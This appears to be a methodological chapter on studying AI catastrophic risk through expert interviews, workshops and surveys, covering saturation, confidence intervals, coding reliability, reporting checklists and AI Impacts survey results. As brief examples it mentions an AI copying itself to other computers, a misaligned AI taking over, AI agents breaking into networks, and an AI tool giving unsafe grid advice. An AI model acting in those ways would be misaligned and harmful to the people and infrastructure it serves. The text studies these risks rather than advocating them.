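Interviewers commonly stop at saturation, the point at which further interviews yield few or no new themes. *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (Guest, Bunce and Johnson, 2006) is the best-known test of how soon this happens. The team had interviewed 60 women at high risk of HIV, 30 in Ghana and 30 in Nigeria, most of them sex workers, about how openly women discuss sex and how accurately they report it to researchers. They labelled each idea in the transcripts with a code and counted the new codes in each batch of six interviews.

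The first six interviews produced 80 codes and the next six another 20. Together, these 12 produced 92% of the 109 codes from all 30 interviews in Ghana. The 30 Nigerian interviews added only five more, four of which were variations on existing ideas. The first 12 interviews had therefore produced 88% of the final 114 codes.

Guest and colleagues attached conditions that people who cite the number 12 often leave out. Their interviewees were similar to one another, the study had narrow aims, and everyone answered much the same questions. For studies that compare groups, they suggested choosing 12 people from each. For the five fields in the grid above, that would mean 60 interviews.

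Their first 12 interviews produced 35 of the 36 most common codes but missed seven of the 39 least common. Missing rare codes matters little in a study of shared attitudes, but in a risk assessment, a danger that only one virologist mentions may be the most important thing in the transcripts.

Later studies have mostly supported the figure of 12 for similar kinds of research. Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reviewed 23 articles, 17 using real data and six using statistical models. Excluding outliers, the studies reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews, with a mean of 12 to 13. The outliers ranged from five interviews, in a study with broad categories and similar participants, to as many as 40, in a study looking for themes across four countries. Most of the studies concerned health, and only three of the tests of saturation in interviews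 had a mixed group of participants. Two of those needed 16 interviews and the third needed nine. Three tests are too few to show how many interviews are enough when the sample ranges from AI researchers to hospital planners.

Hearing of an issue also takes fewer interviews than understanding it. In one study in the review, nine interviews produced 91% of the codes, but the researchers needed 16 to 24 to understand what the issues meant to people. An interviewer on AI risk might hear "the model could copy itself to other computers" in the first week and need many more conversations to learn what would prevent that.

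### Objections to saturation

Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, argue that saturation suits only some kinds of research. They are psychologists who developed a widely used method of analysing themes in interviews. In their view, researchers create themes by interpreting what people said, so a new reading is always possible, and interviews yield "nothing new" only when the researcher decides to stop. They also find the criteria for saturation arbitrary, since some studies count a theme as complete after one mention and others after three. They suspect that many researchers choose a sample size based on time and money, then claim saturation to satisfy reviewers. Someone once cited Braun and Clarke as recommending at least 12 interviews to reach saturation, although they had never recommended this.

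Their point about interpretation matters less for a risk assessment than for a study of personal experience. Officials often want a list of fairly concrete things, such as weak points in a network or steps in an attack, and it makes sense to ask whether the list has stopped growing. But another of their objections applies fully, which is that saturation is almost guaranteed if the interviewer's questions become the themes. Someone who asks every expert about cyber attack, engineered disease and loss of control, and then sorts the answers under those three headings, will find no new headings after the first interview. Saturation also depends on how finely the analyst divides the material, since "cyber attack" can be treated as one theme or as forty.

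Researchers who claim saturation should therefore report how they judged it and how many new themes their last few interviews produced. Hennink and Kaiser, who view the concept much more favorably, also want researchers to explain how they assessed it. For a mixed sample, counting new themes separately for each field would be more informative, because ten AI researchers repeating each other doesn't show whether more interviews with water engineers would produce new themes.

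Malterud, Siersma and Guassora (2016), in *Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies*, propose a different guide called information power, by which a study needs fewer interviewees the more relevant information each one holds. They list five things that affect information power: how narrow the study's aim is, how closely the participants fit that aim, whether the study builds on established theory, how good the conversations are, and whether the analysis goes deeply into a few cases or compares many. For an imaginary study of how patients care for diabetic foot ulcers, they thought six to ten varied participants might be enough.

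The same reasoning applies to AI risk. A study of how one country's grid operators would respond to an AI-assisted intrusion has a narrow aim and obvious people to ask, so eight good interviews might be enough. A study of every route to an AI catastrophe would need many more, because its aim is very broad, there is little theory to build on, and each participant knows only one part of the subject. Malterud and colleagues say that their model is not a checklist for calculating a number, and that researchers should keep reassessing the sample during the study. This is sensible but awkward for an official who has to put a figure in a contract. One solution is to budget for a range and release the second half of the money when the first interviews show which cells need more interviews.

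### What twenty interviews say about a proportion

Both approaches assess whether a study has collected enough ideas. They don't measure how many experts hold an idea or how likely a disaster is. If the last ten interviews bring no new themes, the interviewer has probably heard most of the common arguments, including weak ones. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, is a good model for how to word this limit. Its six interviews inform case studies that "do not establish prevalence or generalizable claims".

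Some arithmetic shows how little a small sample could say about proportions even in ideal conditions. Suppose 10% of experts hold a certain view and an interviewer picks experts at random from a large field. Each interviewee has a 90% chance of not holding it, so the chance of missing it in 12 interviews is 0.9 multiplied by itself 12 times, or about 28%. The chance of hearing it at least once is then

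1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 72%.

A view held by 10% of experts has about an 88% chance of coming up at least once in 20 interviews, and it takes 29 interviews to raise that chance above 95%. If only 1% of experts hold the view, the chance of hearing it in 20 interviews is about 18%.

This assumes that everyone who holds the view mentions it. Guest and colleagues caution that a person who doesn't mention something in an open-ended interview may still think it important. If only half of those who hold the view held by 10% bring it up, the chance of hearing it in 12 interviews falls to about 46%. Asking about it directly would help, but only if the interviewer already knows of it.

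Now suppose that 14 of 20 randomly chosen experts say that loss of control is a serious danger. The share in the sample is 70%, but the share in the whole field could be quite different by chance. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate how different. For a sample share p, a sample size n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

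If 14 of 20 interviewees agreed, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 85%, so the field could be split almost evenly or in broad agreement. If 140 of 200 agreed, the interval would narrow to between 63% and 76%.

Strictly, a purposive sample doesn't justify any of these figures. The formulas assume that every expert had the same chance of selection, which requires a defined population and a random draw from it. There is no complete list of experts on AI catastrophe, and an interviewer who reserves places for dissenters deliberately gives some people a better chance than others. The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If 40% of a field is worried, and worried people are three times as likely to accept an invitation, about two thirds of the interviewees will be worried, or 13 in 20. The Wilson interval around 13 in 20 starts at about 43%, so it excludes the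 true figure of 40%. Interviewing 200 people in the same way would produce a narrower interval that lay even further from 40%.

Methodologists have argued about such formulas for years. *Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori* describes how Fugard and Potts proposed a statistical calculation of sample size in 2015, which several other researchers criticized. Hennink and Kaiser also reject this kind of formula because it assumes random samples and a known prevalence, and they worry that it makes a study seem more scientific than it is. They are right that it can't certify a sample as large enough, but it is still useful for calculating the best case. Even with perfect random selection, 12 interviews would miss a view held by 10% of experts more than a quarter of the time, so nobody should assume that 12 hand-picked interviewees have covered the minority opinions.

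### Experts who share their mistakes

The Wilson interval estimates the share of experts who hold a view, but a government usually wants to know whether that view is right. On that question, 20 experts may provide far less evidence than 20 independent sources would, because they have read the same papers, attended the same workshops and perhaps been misled by the same early result. If one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong in the same direction.

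A simple formula gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose that n experts each estimate the same quantity, that their errors are equally large on average, and that every pair of errors has the same correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If each expert's error has variance s², the variance of the error in their average is s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m fully independent experts it would be s²/m. Setting the two equal gives

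m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With a correlation of only 0.1, 20 experts are worth about seven independent ones, and 200 experts, roughly the number Gladstone consulted, are worth about ten. Adding more experts can't raise the equivalent number above 1 divided by the correlation, which here is ten. At a correlation of 0.3, both 20 and 200 experts are worth about three.

The value of r in these examples is a guess. Measuring it would require comparing many expert estimates with outcomes, and for AI catastrophes there are no outcomes to compare. Real correlations would also differ from pair to pair, and would be higher between two colleagues at one company than between a virologist and a banker. The formula applies to averaging numerical estimates, not to searching for new themes, where one unusual interviewee can add more than the previous ten.

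Correlation between experts' errors is a reason to fill the grid. If the correlation is 0.1, twenty experts from one community provide about as much information as seven independent experts. If ten of the 20 come instead from a second community whose errors are unrelated to the first's, the figure rises to about 10.5. The real gain would be smaller, since AI researchers and power engineers read some of the same news, but it requires no extra interviews.

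## Conducting, analysing and reporting expert interviews

After choosing the interviewees, the interviewer writes a topic guide, which lists the subjects to cover and the main questions on each. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) used one to interview 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. They asked about each person's job, the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well current governance deals with those dangers, the obstacles to improving it, and the role of democratic processes. They also prepared follow-up questions, and the interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes.

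An interview guide for a national assessment can follow a similar order. It can start with the interviewee's job, to establish what they have been in a position to see. The interviewer can then ask an open question about how AI could seriously harm the country, before mentioning any particular danger. If the interviewer brings up loss of control first, nobody can tell later whether the interviewee would have raised it unprompted. For each harm the interviewee names, the interviewer can ask how it would unfold step by step and what might stop it. The interviewer can also ask what a well-informed critic would say, since people often know the best objections to their own views.

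Piloting the guide on two or three people outside the sample shows which questions people misunderstand. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, asked 17 AI safety experts what the first "human-level AI" would look like, defined as a system that could do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a person. Interviewees often objected to this definition and answered a question they liked better. McLean gradually changed the questions in response to feedback, and acknowledges that people were often answering subtly different ones. A pilot would probably have exposed the problem earlier. If a question has to change midway, the interviewer can send the new version to earlier interviewees.

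### A leading question and a neutral one

AI Impacts asked the worried researchers in its interview series, "What evidence do you find most convincing for existential risk from AI?" The question suited a project that wanted their best evidence, but it would be leading with a mixed group of experts, because it assumes that convincing evidence exists and does not ask for evidence against the risk. The previous question on the list asked interviewees for their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, so some may have felt obliged to defend the number they had just given.

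For a national assessment, a neutral version might be: "What, if anything, makes it more or less likely that AI will contribute to an event that kills over 1,000 people in this country in the next five years?" The words "if anything" make it easy to answer "nothing", and "more or less likely" prompts experts to give evidence on both sides. The 1,000-death threshold is only an example.

Follow-up questions then separate what the interviewee saw from what they infer. Good ones include "How do you know?" and "Would a log or an email show that?" The interviewer needs enough technical knowledge to notice when an answer shifts between observation and inference. Nathan and Hyams found such knowledge very useful, though they recognised that an interviewer who becomes invested in a subject may start to take sides.

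### From an answer to a finding

Recordings and transcripts generally capture people's views more accurately than an interviewer's notes, according to *Consolidated criteria for reporting qualitative research (COREQ)*, a checklist for interview and focus-group studies (Tong, Sainsbury and Craig, 2007). If security officials refuse to be recorded, a second person can take notes, and the report should explain why there is no recording.

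Researchers then code the transcripts so that they can compare what different people said on the same point. For example, an engineer at an electricity company might describe an AI tool that advised staff to switch on a power line while a crew was repairing it. The shift leader noticed in time, but the engineer adds that the whole region might otherwise have lost power. A coder could apply three labels to this answer: "unsafe advice from AI (seen)", "person caught the error (seen)" and "regional blackout (inferred)".

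Suppose that one of the three other engineers in the sample describes a similar error, which staff also caught, and another says that automatic protection would have confined any blackout to one substation. The finding might read: "Two of four engineers had seen an AI tool give unsafe switching advice. Staff caught the error both times. The engineers disagreed about how far a blackout could have spread." This is less dramatic than "AI could black out a region", but analysts can trace every part of it to a passage in a transcript.

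Nathan and Hyams show how codes can build up into a broader theme. They placed the code "disaster as motivator" under "reactiveness", which they placed under "scepticism", their first theme. In late 2019, for instance, a government adviser told them that the world would take pandemics seriously only after something terrible happened. They also placed the code "optimism" under "scepticism". Readers would not guess this from the theme's name alone, so it helps to publish the list of codes.

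It is best for two people to code at least some of the transcripts separately and compare results. Simple percentages of agreement can mislead. Suppose both coders read the same 100 passages and each marks ten as being about loss of control, but only five of their choices are the same. They agree on 90 passages, because both left 85 unmarked, but coders marking ten passages each at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

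κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With a kappa of 0.44, the coders should discuss what counts as loss of control, write a clearer definition and code again. Even a high kappa could reflect shared assumptions, so a team from an AI safety organisation would benefit from recruiting a sceptic as its second coder.

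Researchers should then search the transcripts for contrary cases. Nathan and Hyams noticed that some interviewees, when asked about future threats, soon turned to practical improvements in existing policy. They reported this "problem-solving mindset" as a departure from the general scepticism. Making a finding vaguer can remove such exceptions, but it also makes the finding less useful to policymakers. A minister could not act on the statement that "AI could affect infrastructure", even if every expert agreed with it.

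Finally, the researchers send interviewees their transcripts to check for errors and the draft findings to check the interpretation. Some people will want to soften what they said, perhaps after talking to their employer. A reasonable rule is that interviewees can correct mistakes and add explanations, but the researchers keep the original transcript on file and nobody can veto the findings. AI Impacts asked permission before publishing its interview summaries and was still waiting for permission for some of them in July 2024. Asking permission is considerate, but it means the published set depends partly on who agrees.

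### Reporting the method with COREQ

COREQ's 32 items, which Tong and colleagues drew mostly from 22 earlier checklists, cover the research team, the study design, and the analysis. Researchers should report who did the interviews, what the interviewees knew about the interviewer's aims, and whether anyone else was in the room, since an engineer may speak less freely with the company's lawyer present. Other items cover how many people refused to take part, how many people coded the data, whether interviewees commented on the findings, and whether the report discusses minor themes as well as major ones.

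Tong and colleagues admitted that they had no evidence yet that the checklist would improve reporting, and reporting is still incomplete. *Emotional Experiences of the Home‐Dwelling Older Adults During the Isolation* (2025), a review of 43 interview studies from the Covid-19 pandemic, found that the studies reported about 26 of the checklist's 32 items on average and that none reported all of them. Only six gave the number of people who refused or dropped out, and only eight described the interviewer's assumptions or interests. Those are two of the most important items in research on AI risk, because worried people may be more willing to be interviewed and many interviewers have strong opinions.

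A full score is also little evidence of quality, since researchers can thoroughly describe a badly chosen sample. Braun and Clarke (2024), in *Reporting guidelines for qualitative research*, object to applying one checklist to every kind of interview study. In the research they favour, researchers use their own perspective to interpret the material, so it makes little sense to treat that perspective as a source of error. As with saturation, this objection matters less when an official wants a concrete fact, such as whether an AI tool gave dangerous advice.

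### Rating each finding with GRADE-CERQual

COREQ helps readers see what the researchers did, but readers still have to decide how far to trust each finding. GRADE-CERQual, first developed in 2010 for a World Health Organization guideline, is a method for doing this. Reviewers start each finding at "high" confidence and lower it to "moderate", "low" or "very low" if they have concerns on any of four tests (Lewin, Glenton and colleagues, 2015, *Using Qualitative Evidence in Decision Making for Health and Social Interventions*). The table borrows these tests to assess Nathan and Hyams's finding that policymakers doubt existing arrangements for global catastrophes, supposing that an official wanted to use the finding in a national AI assessment in 2026.

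| Test | Question | Policymakers' doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Methodological limitations | Were there problems in the design or conduct of the research? | Some concern: recruitment began with trusted contacts, and the guide asked about obstacles, which invites criticism |
| Coherence | Does the finding fit the data, and can the researchers explain the exceptions? | Minor concern: doubts came up across technologies and institutions, and the researchers discuss exceptions |
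| Adequacy | Are the data detailed and plentiful enough for this claim? | Enough to show that such doubts exist, too little to show how common they are |
| Relevance | Do the people, place and period match the question? | Serious concern: the interviews date from 2019 and 2020, span several institutions and countries, and cover biotechnology too |

The finding would deserve low confidence as a statement about one country's preparations for AI today, mainly because its relevance is limited. It would deserve much more confidence as a statement about what some experienced policymakers thought in 2020.

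How much interview data is adequate depends on the claim. Glenton, Carlsen and colleagues (2018), in *Applying GRADE-CERQual to qualitative evidence synthesis findings*, note that one detailed interview can show that an experience is possible, and three can show that people experience the same thing very differently. They had almost no concern about a finding that parents received too little information about vaccines, although the data from its 17 studies were often superficial, because the claim was simple. They had serious concerns about a finding that some hospitals in Benin and Sierra Leone would not let mothers or babies leave until they paid their bills, because the claim was unexpected and was supported by only two studies with few details. Low confidence in such a finding is a reason to investigate it further rather than dismiss it.

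GRADE-CERQual was made for syntheses, which combine the findings of several qualitative studies, and Lewin and colleagues say that it is not for appraising a single study. An official with one set of 20 interviews therefore shouldn't write "GRADE-CERQual: moderate" beside a finding. The four questions still apply, as does the practice of judging each finding separately and giving reasons. A government could use the full method by combining several interview studies of AI risk, but it would need to check for people interviewed in more than one.

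### Anonymous experts

Experts speak more frankly when nobody can trace their words, especially if they are criticising an employer or describing a weakness in a power station. But anonymity makes their claims hard to check, as with those of the unnamed laboratory employees in Gladstone's report. Giving a job title instead of a name is a compromise, but it can still identify the expert, because in a small country "head of AI at a grid operator" may describe only one person.

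Numbering the interviewees lets readers see how much of the published evidence comes from each person. Nathan and Hyams give a number and usually a rough job description with each quotation. Interviewee 12, a UN specialist in health security, is quoted under all four of their themes, and interviewee 03, who also had UN experience, is quoted under three. The themes may, however, have wider support than the quotations suggest. McLean instead quotes many interviewees by name, which lets readers compare the quotations with what those people have written elsewhere. Naming suits researchers who already argue in public, but it would stop most whistleblowers from speaking.

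An independent audit of the transcripts offers more protection against error and selective quotation. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, confirms that the interviewees exist and hold the jobs described, and compares quotations with the recordings. The auditor also counts how many people and organisations support each main claim and looks for contrary passages the researchers left out. The government can then publish the auditor's conclusions without the names. COREQ has no item for such an audit, although four of the earlier checklists included "outside checks". However, an audit can't show that an interviewee was telling the truth.

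### What five projects disclosed

Researchers working on AI and catastrophic risk differ widely in how much they reveal about their methods. Two of the projects below relied partly or wholly on workshops. *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues, 2025) is a study of Dutch national security by the Dutch think tank Clingendael for the country's intelligence service and its digital infrastructure regulator. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held with Canada's Privy Council Office.

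| Study | Participants | Selection | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nathan and Hyams | 16 people in government, international bodies, civil society and business | For a range of seniority, institutions and technologies, starting from trusted contacts and organisations | Too few to generalise about policymakers |
| McLean | 17 AI safety experts | For varied opinions and backgrounds, seniority and ease of contact | All took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously |
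| AI Impacts | AI risk researchers, no total stated | People the group knew or knew of | Not an unbiased review |
| Gomes and colleagues | No number for interviews or workshop | Not explained for interviews; workshop drew on think tanks, government and the AI sector | Scenarios are speculative; AGI is out of scope |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | About 30 in a one-day workshop | Officials, AI researchers and industry representatives; no selection rule | Not "authoritative or comprehensive" |

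McLean is the most open about weaknesses. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential AI safety organisation, was available for an interview, although many interviewees criticised it. One chart shows how many major breakthroughs each interviewee thought human-level AI would need, and McLean admits inferring some of the answers from the "vibe" of the conversation. Such a chart doesn't belong in a government assessment, but readers at least know how McLean got the answers.

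McLean also explains how to read the counts. Of the 17 interviewees, seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly disagreed. The other eight may not have discussed it in a way that revealed their view. Anywhere from seven to 15 interviewees could therefore accept the story, so it would be wrong to report that 41% of AI safety experts believe it.

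Nathan and Hyams describe their method in the most detail and mostly claim only what it supports. They say their interviews show the range and types of attitudes among policymakers. Their phrase "widespread scepticism" is slightly stronger than 16 interviews can support, unless it refers only to their interviewees.

### From expert conversations to scenarios

Gomes and colleagues draw ten "key takeaways" from interviews, published literature and a workshop, but don't show which takeaways came from which source. One is that the real risk is "not AI itself" but how governments, companies and citizens use it. At least some of McLean's interviewees would reject that, since they feared a takeover by AI. Gomes and colleagues don't report how many of their own experts agreed, or whether any objected. They also date their scenario workshop to 8 April 2025 in one place and to May in others.

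They then picked two major uncertainties: how much access the Netherlands will have to advanced AI, and how far AI will spread through everyday life. Combining these gave four possible futures for the workshop to discuss. Gomes and colleagues published the three that differed most from the present. In the first, AI-guided drones attack container ships in Rotterdam. In the second, AI agents transform the economy and intensify international rivalry. In the third, Europe depends entirely on American or Chinese systems.

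The final step was to rate each scenario's impact on six Dutch security interests as low, medium or high. Gomes and colleagues do not explain who set the ratings or what separates "medium" from "high". They rate the drone scenario's impact on the international legal order as low, but they also say that a lack of effective rules undermines the country's ability to uphold that order. There may be a good reason for the rating, but a reader can't reconstruct it. They say they are exploring what could happen, not forecasting what will, so the scenarios are best used to test whether Dutch plans would hold up.

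The organisers of the Canadian workshop wrote the scenarios beforehand and sent them to participants in a background paper. Three of the five scenarios assumed that by 2030 someone had built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The discussion therefore isn't evidence that participants expected this. Cass-Beggs and da Mota nevertheless report, as the workshop's "overarching finding", that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. This advice may be sensible, but it rests largely on the background research and the organisers' judgement.

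The participants added their views on what might follow. In the group that imagined the United States controlling the only superintelligence, several people saw nuclear confrontation as the main danger, perhaps because a rival would strike before the gap in power grew too wide. Anyone who quotes this view should also state the group's assumption. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, and the report mostly attributes views to "some" or "many" participants. To their credit, Cass-Beggs and da Mota put the discussion in a separate appendix and invited participants to comment on a draft.

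Unlike separate interviews, workshops let an intelligence officer correct an engineer on the spot. But participants hear one another's answers before giving their own, and officials may not want to describe their agency's weaknesses in front of companies. Organisers can reduce both problems by interviewing each participant privately beforehand and recording which views changed during the workshop.

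## Using large surveys of experts

In autumn 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked for two of the companies, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are overrepresented, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news story from Smartmania. Viewers can learn from the interviews why some insiders are frightened, but only a survey can measure how many other researchers share their fear.

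The answers to a survey show how much experts disagree and what share of them consider a risk serious. With enough respondents, researchers can also compare subgroups, such as academics and company staff. If they repeat the questions every few years, they can see how opinion changes.

The main thing large surveys lose is the reasoning behind the answers. A respondent types "10%", and nobody asks why or checks how the person understood the question. An interviewer would often notice a misunderstanding within a minute, but in a survey the resulting answer is averaged with the rest. Organisers can also misread their own questions. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, this happened with the institute's repeated survey of AI experts. The institute asked participants to predict how the panel itself would later judge AI progress, then misreported what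 their answers meant. It corrected the report after readers pointed out the error.

### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. Researchers are eligible for an invitation if they have published at leading AI conferences or, in more recent rounds, in one journal. The first two rounds covered two venues, and AI Impacts expanded the survey to six venues in 2023.

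*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported answers from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those invited. The organisers offered $50 for taking part and sent many reminders. They had also tested the questions on people who talked aloud while answering, which catches some of the misunderstandings an interviewer would notice.

Each respondent saw only some of the questions, chosen at random. About half received the general question on extinction, and the rest received one of two variants. AI Impacts found that on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so the smaller totals for the extinction question come mainly from this random assignment and not, as some critics concluded, from people skipping it.

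The 2023 figures are out of date, because AI Impacts ran another round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, says the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After removing people they had invited by mistake, they analysed 1,580 responses. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the group's previous round was larger.

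The table shows the four rounds. "High-level machine intelligence" means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Round | Respondents | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome | Year by which high-level machine intelligence is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5%, for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
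| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

Because AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical, the trend is more informative than any single figure. Researchers moved their forecast date 19 years earlier over eight years. Support for giving AI safety research more priority also rose, from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 (*2022 AI expert survey results*) and 72% in 2024. The date changed most between 2022 and 2023, when AI Impacts also expanded the list of venues, so a change in who answered might explain part of the shift. Even the newest answers predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' networks.

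### How wording changes the answers

The general question is about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One variant adds a limit of 100 years. The other is about the probability that human inability to control AI systems will cause the same outcome.

In 2023 the median answer was 5% for the general question, 5% for the 100-year version and 10% for the version about loss of control. These medians are inconsistent as probabilities, because extinction through loss of control is one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of the ways together. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. *2022 AI expert survey results* suggests instead that a similar gap in the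 previous round arose because the median happened to lie close to the divide between people answering 5% and people answering 10%.

Adding the time limit made little difference either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for the 100-year version and 16.2% for the version with no limit. Either most respondents think the danger falls within a century, or they paid little attention to the time limit.

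Wording has a much larger effect on dates. AI Impacts asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when every occupation would become fully automatable. In 2023 the 50% dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. In 2024 the dates were 2042 and 2098, and the organisers still couldn't fully explain the gap. A journalist could accurately report either date and leave readers with very different impressions of the urgency. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, pools the two questions and recommends giving a range, from a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103.

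The answer format can matter even more than the question. In a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, which AI Impacts discusses, respondents saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those given in the usual format. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replies that, to her knowledge, researchers have seen this effect only once. She adds that someone who means a tiny fraction of a percent would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She is probably right that rounding can't explain so many answers of 10% and above. Still, officials should hesitate to copy a figure into a risk register if a different answer format might have changed it so much.

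Open-ended questions produce different results. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more, day to day, about fraud or unemployment. But a minister who heard only one of these findings would have a poor idea of what researchers think.

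### Why the median and the mean differ

On the general question in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Eleven invented answers with a similar pattern show how the two averages come apart:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40, 80.

The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean is the total of the answers, 173, divided by eleven, or about 15.7%. Nearly half of that total comes from the one person who answered 80%. One newspaper could use these answers to report that the typical expert sees a 1-in-20 chance of disaster, and another could report that experts on average see a chance of nearly 1 in 6.

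Now suppose that one of the two people who answered 5% changes to 10%. The median doubles to 10%, but the mean rises only to about 16.2%. Something like this may have happened between the last two rounds, when the median on the general question doubled from 5% to 10% but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The headline "Researchers' fear of extinction doubles in a year" would be defensible but misleading.

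Median probabilities also don't necessarily add up to 100%. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first round, researchers divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. The medians were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, which add up to 80%.

The median better reflects what a typical respondent thinks, while the mean gives more weight to very worried respondents. For many purposes, the share of respondents above a threshold is clearer than either. Across all three versions of the extinction question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

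None of these figures is the probability of extinction. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median of widely scattered answers as a joint statement. Its first sentence gave 5% as the chance that AI would become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity, but the question about control had a median of 10%. Both that question and the one behind the 5% figure covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction.

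### The people who did not answer

If the 1,489 people who answered an extinction question in 2024 were a random sample, the margin of error on that 51% would be about 2.5 percentage points. But nine in ten of the people invited never replied. If researchers who give at least 10% were twice as likely to reply as the others, they would make up only about 34% of everyone invited. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) made this kind of objection to the 2023 round, arguing that unconcerned researchers may not have opened the survey.

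Self-selection can have large effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a poll of the audience at a Harvard University event, using a slightly altered version of the general question. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, three times the figure for AI researchers in 2023. The change in wording and two years of AI progress may explain some of the gap, but people who choose to attend an event about existential risk are also an unusual group.

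AI Impacts has several replies. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions on extinction. The organisers also looked up details of many people who hadn't responded. Women were about two thirds as likely as the average invitee to take part, and those who did tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but women were only about a tenth of the people invited. People who had done their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction, so more responses from that group would have made the results more alarming.

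This comparison is more than most surveys attempt, but it covers only publicly available facts, not how worried the nonrespondents are. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined its survey to explain why, and only twelve did. Two of them said they disliked the likely consequences of such research, among other reasons.

In 2023, the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This is the organisers' best argument that campaigners didn't produce the headline figure, since campaigners are very unlikely to be in that group. But it also strengthens the concern that 5% may simply be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", because people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. AI Impacts points out that those who had thought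 about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers. That suggests people remain worried after thinking it through, though it doesn't show that the number is accurate.

### Framing, funding and expertise

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers invited to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He objected that for some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions on extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, noted that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI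 ethics.

Van Erven fairly describes what surveys leave out, and interviews about mechanisms are the natural remedy. The charge that the questions steer people towards predicting catastrophe is weaker, because respondents evidently felt free to rank other dangers higher. In 2024, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

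The funding objection is that AI Impacts has taken money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has made AI catastrophe one of its priorities. Grace replies that such funding is easy to find, so there is little need to please any funder, and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias. She also points to her own published arguments against the view that AI will cause extinction. A sponsor probably has more influence over which questions are asked than over how thousands of strangers answer them, and the wording of these questions is public.

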